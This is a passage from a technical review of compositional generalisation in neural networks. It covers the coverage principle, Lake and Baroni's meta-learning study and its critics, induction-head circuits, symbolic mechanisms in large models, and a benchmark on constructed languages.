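The coverage of a training set consists of its own inputs and every input that a learner can reach from them by swapping equivalent fragments, once or repeatedly. The principle says that a learner that relies only on such swaps can't be expected to generalise any further. Suppose the training data contain these three chains:

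- Paris, capital of, continent → Europe
- Lyon, city in, continent → Europe
- Lyon, city in, currency → euro

"Paris, capital of" and "Lyon, city in" share one context and give the same output in it, so they are equivalent for k = 1. Swapping them in the last chain gives the right answer for "Paris, capital of, currency". But one shared context is weak evidence, because "Berlin, capital of, continent" also leads to Europe, and a learner that treated Berlin and Paris as interchangeable on that basis would answer questions about language incorrectly. A higher k makes such false matches less likely.

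Chang and colleagues tested this with two random functions, one applied to the output of the other, and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test item made of familiar steps for k = 1. But even with 10,000 examples, a transformer learned items with little supporting evidence much more slowly than items with a lot.

They also worked out how much data a learner of this kind needs for complete generalisation. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the number of training examples N must grow roughly as

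$$N \sim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The data required grows quadratically with vocabulary size n for k = 1, and the exponent approaches 2.5 as k increases. In the experiments the exponent was 2.26, so doubling the vocabulary required almost five times as much data. The exponent hardly changed between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. Some of this growth is unavoidable because each function is a random table with n² entries, and any learner needs on the order of n² examples to see them all. Reliance on swaps adds at most a factor of about √n. Chains of three functions had a larger exponent, but when the models wrote out their intermediate results, the growth was nearly the same for two, three and five steps.

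Swapping fragments works badly when part of the input affects more than one step. Chang and colleagues built a task in which the middle token affected both steps, so two fragments with the same intermediate result were interchangeable only if they also shared that token. Even with nearly all possible combinations in training, the models didn't generalise fully in the usual training time. One reached 96% after 36,000 epochs, but it had learned separate vectors for the same intermediate result, depending on the middle token. Having the models write out the intermediate result helped but didn't solve the problem.

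### Whether looped models contradict it

Looped models seem at first to do what the coverage principle rules out. The definition of coverage compares fragments within inputs of one fixed length, so single facts provide no evidence about chains. A chain that contains an isolated fact is therefore outside the coverage, yet looped models solve most such chains. Even standard transformers solve many chains in which only the first fact is isolated.

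But Chang and colleagues use coverage to define pattern matching, not to limit everything a network can learn. They list reusing one operation in several places, for example through shared weights, as a separate way to generalise. Their own task doesn't allow such reuse, because its two functions are different. Looped models therefore don't contradict the principle. However, no success outside the coverage could refute it either, since any such success would count as a different mechanism. Its predictions about which covered items a model learns first are easier to test.

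Their test outside the coverage also differs from Wang's in using steps that never occurred in training, even on their own. The functions are random, so the training data doesn't determine the answers, and the models' chance-level accuracy on this test isn't evidence that they fail to compose.

The two sets of results are consistent if fragments may differ in length. In training, "France, currency" and "Paris, capital of, currency" both lead to the euro. A learner could conclude that "Paris, capital of" is interchangeable with "France". Replacing "Paris, capital of" with "France" turns a chain into a single fact, and the training data contain all the single facts. The similar vectors in the looped model suggest that it does something close to this.

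### What follows for large pretrained models

Large language models have shown similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often knew both facts but failed to combine them without writing out the steps, and the gap was as wide in larger models as in smaller ones. Kohli and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who fine-tuned pretrained models on new facts. The models could chain two new facts only if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, but they could also chain a new fact with one from pretraining. The layers where facts are stored might explain why facts from pretraining were easier to combine. A fact that pretraining text uses in many ways is more likely to have a copy in the upper layers, but the small-model experiments didn't test this explanation.

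Large models may still be able to chain the facts they know, because a well-known fact occurs in many contexts in pretraining text, some of which already combine it with other facts. Failure to combine facts is more likely to affect rare facts and facts added by fine-tuning. It also concerns answers given directly, since a model that reasons in writing can avoid it by naming the bridge entity, as current models commonly do on harder questions.

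The small models were also trained on far more chains per fact than ordinary text may provide. Zhang and colleagues note that one collection of real two-hop questions has only about 0.5 chains per fact, compared with 7.2 in their training data. They reached that ratio only by selecting an unusually well-connected part of Wikidata. In ordinary text, even chains of practised facts may be too rare for grokking.

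Looped language models now exist at larger scales, including Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights. According to Kohli and colleagues, one analysis of Huginn found little evidence that it reasons internally, while another found that its internal states differ between correct and incorrect answers. Neither analysis shows whether looping lets a large model chain facts that its training data never combined. A direct test would be to teach a looped model and a standard one the same new facts singly, then ask both models questions that require chaining those facts, without letting them write the middle step.

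## New words defined in the prompt

A prompt can supply the meaning of a word when the model's weights don't contain it, as with "mip" in the toy language. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer to combine meanings supplied in the prompt and compared it with people on the same task.

### Training on 100,000 small languages

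Meta-learning for compositionality replaces one large training set with many small tasks called episodes. Each episode has its own language, which a program generates at random. Four words stand for colours, and three others stand for functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of neighbouring words. The model receives up to 14 example phrases with their meanings and a new phrase to interpret. The same eight words recur throughout the 100,000 training episodes, but their meanings keep changing, so the model can't rely on storing "dax means yellow" in its weights and has to find the meaning in the examples each time. Its weights stay fixed during the test.

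These are the 14 examples from one version of the test language:

| What the examples show | Examples |
|---|---|
| Colours | dax → yellow; fep → red; blicket → pink; gazzer → green |
| "Wif" | blicket wif → pink pink pink; dax wif → yellow yellow yellow |
| "Zup" | blicket zup fep → pink red pink; fep zup dax → red yellow red |
| "Kiki" | blicket kiki fep → red pink; dax kiki blicket → pink yellow |
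| Several functions | blicket wif kiki fep → red pink pink pink; blicket kiki fep wif → red red red pink; fep kiki dax zup blicket → yellow pink yellow red; fep zup dax kiki blicket → pink red yellow red |

One of the ten test phrases is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The examples show that "wif" repeats a colour three times, "zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what is on either side of it. The longer examples show that "kiki" applies last, so the left side first becomes green red green and the right side becomes yellow yellow yellow. Swapping them gives the answer, yellow yellow yellow green red green.

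"Gazzer" occurs in the examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The answer is also longer than any in the examples, which have at most four colours. A careful reader can still work out the answer, so the test is fair.

### People and the transformer on the same task

Twenty-five people learned this language online, with words and colours assigned at random. They first practised each function separately, and the examples stayed on the screen so they didn't have to remember them. Lake and Baroni excluded five other people who failed attention checks, and any answers from stages where a participant had not reproduced the examples.

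| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

A model would make the first kind of error if it answered "gazzer wif" with green and one other colour, as if "wif" were also a colour word. It would make the second kind if it answered "fep kiki gazzer" with red green.

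The transformer's figures come from answers sampled from its output probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right, and the average was 92.9%. A transformer trained in the ordinary way on the 14 examples got none of the test phrases right in any of ten runs.

The similar accuracy is partly a product of the design. In a fifth of the training cases, the researchers replaced the correct answer with one that could contain errors of these two kinds, and they chose that share to match the human results. A version trained only on correct answers averaged 93.6%. The comparison therefore shows that a transformer can learn both the rules and typical human errors, but not that it makes the errors for the same reasons as people. The transformer predicted fairly well which phrases people would find difficult, with a correlation of 0.79 across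 the ten. A conventional program given the correct rules and the same kinds of error predicted people's answers about equally well.

In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. People evidently bring such preferences to the task, which helps them choose an answer when the data allow several. After training on some participants' guesses, the transformer predicted the other participants' guesses better than the conventional program did.

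### Results on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni then adapted the method to SCAN. In nearly every training episode, they shuffled the meanings of the four verbs and of "left" and "right". For example, "walk twice" might become "jump twice", with the answer LOOK LOOK because "jump" meant LOOK in that episode. Each phrase came with ten examples from the training set. In the test, the words returned to their normal meanings. For the "jump" split, one of the examples was always "jump" with the answer JUMP. For COGS, they shuffled nouns, names and some verbs, each within its own class.

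| Test | Ordinary training | Training with shuffled meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The same method scored zero on SCAN's length split and on all three structural cases in COGS.

Shuffling closes the gaps in coverage that made the lexical tests hard. During training, "jump" now follows and precedes all kinds of words, and the model writes JUMP in every position. Patel and colleagues' objection to adding such combinations to the training data has less force here, because the meaning of "jump" changes between episodes and the model still has to learn it from an example. But the researchers decided which words could be swapped. For COGS, they specified a class of 406 common nouns and another of 103 names, so the model didn't have to discover which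 words behave alike.

Shuffling words doesn't create new structures, which explains the scores of zero. Lake and Baroni reach much the same conclusion, that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the phrase being tested goes beyond the examples in its own episode.

### Old tokens and a practised skill

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) raise the main objection in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They point out that "dax" is not new to the network, because it is one of eight words that appear throughout training. With fixed weights, the network can't learn a vector for a ninth. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their model can't write new symbols and suggest adding a copying mechanism.

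The experiment therefore tests new meanings for old atoms. This makes failures easier to interpret, because the network has usable vectors for all its words. Any failure must come from not finding the definitions or not applying the rules correctly. In the logic puzzles, the network could also fail because the vectors of unseen tokens had collapsed.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that the training supplies the skill it is supposed to reveal, and would more accurately be called pretraining. To see how general the skill is, they retested the published model that had learned only from correct answers. They generated 100 random phrases in the test language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. Some of the 25 may be ambiguous, since the 14 examples determine the order of the functions only for the combinations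 that Lake and Baroni tested.

Comparing two similar phrases is more informative. The model could interpret "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", one of the original test phrases. If "blicket" replaces the first "gazzer", the correct answer becomes green green green pink green pink. The model gave the correct answer for only 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the examples came in random order, as Lake had suggested. Its accuracy also depended on which colour stood in for green. In the original order, it was 62% with green itself and 16% with yellow.

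The model could also learn only a narrow range of new functions. In training, every function produced between two and eight colours. The model could learn a new function that repeated a colour within that range, though less reliably towards the upper end, but not one that repeated it nine times or gave it just once. It couldn't even copy answers of these lengths from the examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new model without functions that produced four colours, it couldn't learn them reliably, although its training included shorter and longer ones.

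In another of Lake and Baroni's results, their models reached over 99% accuracy on 26 functions that had not occurred in training. All 26 had a length of eight, which the models had practised, so only the arrangements were new. The two results are consistent because the models generalise inside their training space, in Marcus's sense, but fail outside it.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, suspect that the model memorised combinations of functions. If the labels are ignored, 179 of the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni used for validation have a combination that also occurred in training. On the worst of these languages, the model got only 41% of the answers right. Memorised combinations can't explain the results on the language that people learned, however, because Lake and Baroni kept that language out of training under any relabelling.

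Lake and Baroni answer the objection that training supplies the skill by pointing out that people practise too. Children become better at learning words as they grow older, and mathematics and logic take years of schooling. Irie and Lake (2024) generalise this in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, where they argue that a network needs both an incentive to improve a skill and opportunities to practise it. They add that large language models get much of this in training, because they learn to predict very diverse sequences with constant feedback. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that another network with this kind of training could infer rules from examples and combine them on new pairs of colours and animals. Like people, the network did better when related examples were grouped together.

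The reply is a reasonable account of how a network can acquire the skill. It doesn't meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's original demand for an architecture that guarantees systematicity, since Lake and Baroni themselves say the skill comes from the data. It also doesn't show that people have the same weaknesses as the model. Nobody has tested people on the phrases Goodale and Mascarenhas used, but it would be surprising if someone who could learn to repeat a colour three or five times couldn't learn to repeat it four times.

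### New words made of old tokens

Large language models rarely receive an entirely new symbol as input, because the tokenizer splits an invented word into several subword tokens already in the vocabulary. The model still has to treat those tokens together as one name.

Lazić and colleagues examined this in a small additional experiment with their logic puzzles. The names were now invented words, with one token per letter. The researchers generated up to 1,000 words of each length, using letter sequences typical of English, and kept half for the test. They trained separate models on words of up to two, three, four or five letters.

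The models did well with new words of familiar lengths but worse with words just one letter longer than any in training. Models trained on words of up to two or three letters often cut longer ones short. Models trained on longer words had more trouble when the queried name began like another name in the puzzle, as "abcde" and "abcdf" do, and they sometimes repeated the same names in a loop. Names made of several tokens thus reintroduce the problem of unfamiliar lengths, which also caused failures on SCAN.

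### How a model finds a definition in its prompt

To use a definition, a model must find the earlier occurrence of a word and retrieve what followed it. Researchers have traced this ability to pairs of attention heads. Suppose the prompt contains "mip 58" and later "mip" again. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "58" also records that "mip" came before it. At the second "mip", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position with this record and raises the score of "58" as the next token.

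Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed how this pair develops. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens in which a random run of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. The test used runs of 25 tokens and changed how often each token occurred. A model with two layers suddenly learned to copy such runs after about 2,000 training steps, while a model with one layer never did. At the same moment, the matrices of the two heads came to fit together:

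$$W_{QK}W_{OV} \approx \lambda I + \text{noise}$$

Here W_OV determines what the first head passes on, W_QK determines what the second head attends to, and I is the identity matrix. The product therefore gives a high score to any two matching vectors, whichever token they belong to. Boix-Adserà and colleagues had built the same kind of comparison into attention by hand. Variety mattered here too, since the model didn't learn the general rule within 20,000 steps if training reused fewer than about 740 different runs.

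Song and colleagues then switched off induction heads in large pretrained models. In one task, the models had to work out who received something in a short story, and in another, they had to sort words into categories after seeing examples. With ordinary names and labels, switching off these heads hardly lowered accuracy. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names or labels, switching off 50 induction heads lowered accuracy much more than switching off 50 random heads.

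They also tested models on word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and on a version that replaced names and objects with symbols such as "@%". The models wrote out their working.

| Model and problems | All heads working | Without 250 induction heads | Without 250 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, with symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
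| Llama 3 70B, ordinary | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, with symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

The version with symbols used only 12 problem templates, so its higher scores don't mean that symbols make problems easier. Losing the induction heads hurt performance on both versions, probably because the models have to copy intermediate results as they write out a solution. The models thus depend on these heads when a name's meaning comes only from the prompt, but the heads aren't used only for unfamiliar names.

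### Circuits for ABA and ABB

Continuing some patterns requires more than retrieving what followed a word last time. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B the patterns from the infant study, ABA and ABB, using random English tokens. After "cat dog cat" and "red sun red", for example, the model should continue "box pen" with "box". The model continued 95% of the patterns correctly.

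They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and record which of them it matches.
- Symbolic induction heads use these records to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
- Retrieval heads fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To separate a word from its role, Yang and colleagues compared examples like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but "cat" is the A word in the first and the B word in the second. When they copied the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's prediction shifted towards the answer for the other pattern. When they switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. The symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct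 from ordinary induction heads, since the scores that identify the two types correlated at only 0.13.

The heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular words, so the roles are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why the content of a problem affects how well language models, like people, reason about it. They take the circuit as evidence that networks don't need built-in symbols, but also as support for the older claim that reasoning requires symbols of some kind.

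The tokens in this test were familiar words, and nobody knows how many similar patterns Llama had seen. Li and Webb (2026) avoided the second problem in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training models from scratch. Each prompt contained one complete example and one unfinished example. To test whether a model represented the roles separately from the words, they took the vector at the third word, subtracted the model's average internal vector for one pattern, and added its average for the other. They then counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer.

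| Training data | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 patterns | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 patterns | Close to 100% |

These figures are from when each model first reached 95% accuracy. With 100 tokens and two patterns, the model already handled new prompts well, so it must have learned a solution that didn't depend on general roles. Much longer training produced the roles even with the small vocabularies.

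In a second test, Li and Webb trained models on data in which half of the tokens occurred only as A and the other half only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded. By Hadley's standard, the models with larger vocabularies showed strong systematicity, because they could use known words in positions where those words had never appeared in training.

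The transformer's design mattered much less. Roles also emerged in transformers without some features that seem useful for forming them, such as separate queries, keys and values, and even in plain networks without attention. All of Li and Webb's test tokens had occurred in training, so this result doesn't refute the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that fully connected networks can't judge unseen symbols.

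### Invented languages and current models

In 2023, Lake and Baroni also gave their task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest available model. It got 58% right when the examples and test phrases were in order of length and it answered all ten at once, but only 14% when they were in random order. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence that broad pretraining can't replace targeted practice. The result is three years old, though, so it is weak evidence about current models.

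*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 21 constructed languages, including Esperanto, Klingon and Toki Pona. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, translated sentences to and from English. The score, chrF++, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation, so it can penalise a correct translation that uses different words.

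The ten open models averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary, such as Interlingua, but 14.5 from languages whose creators invented the words. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively. The two commercial models generally did better. On Toki Pona, which has about 130 words, they scored 52.1 when translating from English and 34.5 when translating into English. Jeong and colleagues attribute the lower score to the ambiguity of such a small vocabulary.

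These languages already existed, so the models' training data may have included them. In the part of the study closest to the "mip" case, the researchers added dictionary entries to the prompt. For each word in a sentence, they chose the entry with the most similar spelling, which wasn't necessarily the right one.

| Model | Gain, invented vocabulary | Gain, borrowed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.8 points | 5.1 points |
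| OLMo 2 13B | 8.2 points | 6.2 points |

Both models could evidently use definitions from the prompt, and the definitions helped more when the words were less familiar. But both models are small, and the gains don't show how well a frontier model would combine new definitions with rules. GPT-5.5 isn't OpenAI's newest model either, since Jeong and colleagues used a later one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to collect the vocabulary.

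The failures of small models trained from scratch do not show that today's systems would fail too. Those models often had a few dozen words, a handful of functions and no experience with definitions. Frontier models have been trained on far more varied text, can write out intermediate steps and usually receive new words as familiar tokens. With practice, the architecture Lake and Baroni used went from 0% to over 90% on their task.

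A frontier model's success is equally hard to credit to composition when its training data are unknown. Jeong and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text for passages in the constructed languages and found that more exposure went with better translation from and into languages with borrowed vocabulary. Outsiders can't search GPT-5.5's training data. SCAN, COGS and Lake and Baroni's task have been public for years, so the data may include them. Even the invented words may not be new to the model, since Marcus was already using "blicket" in 1998.

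An experimenter can prevent memorised answers by generating new words and random definitions for every test. A high score would then show that the model can combine definitions it has just received, but not how many similar exercises it had needed in training to learn this. Goodale and Mascarenhas raise the same question about Lake and Baroni's 100,000 languages.
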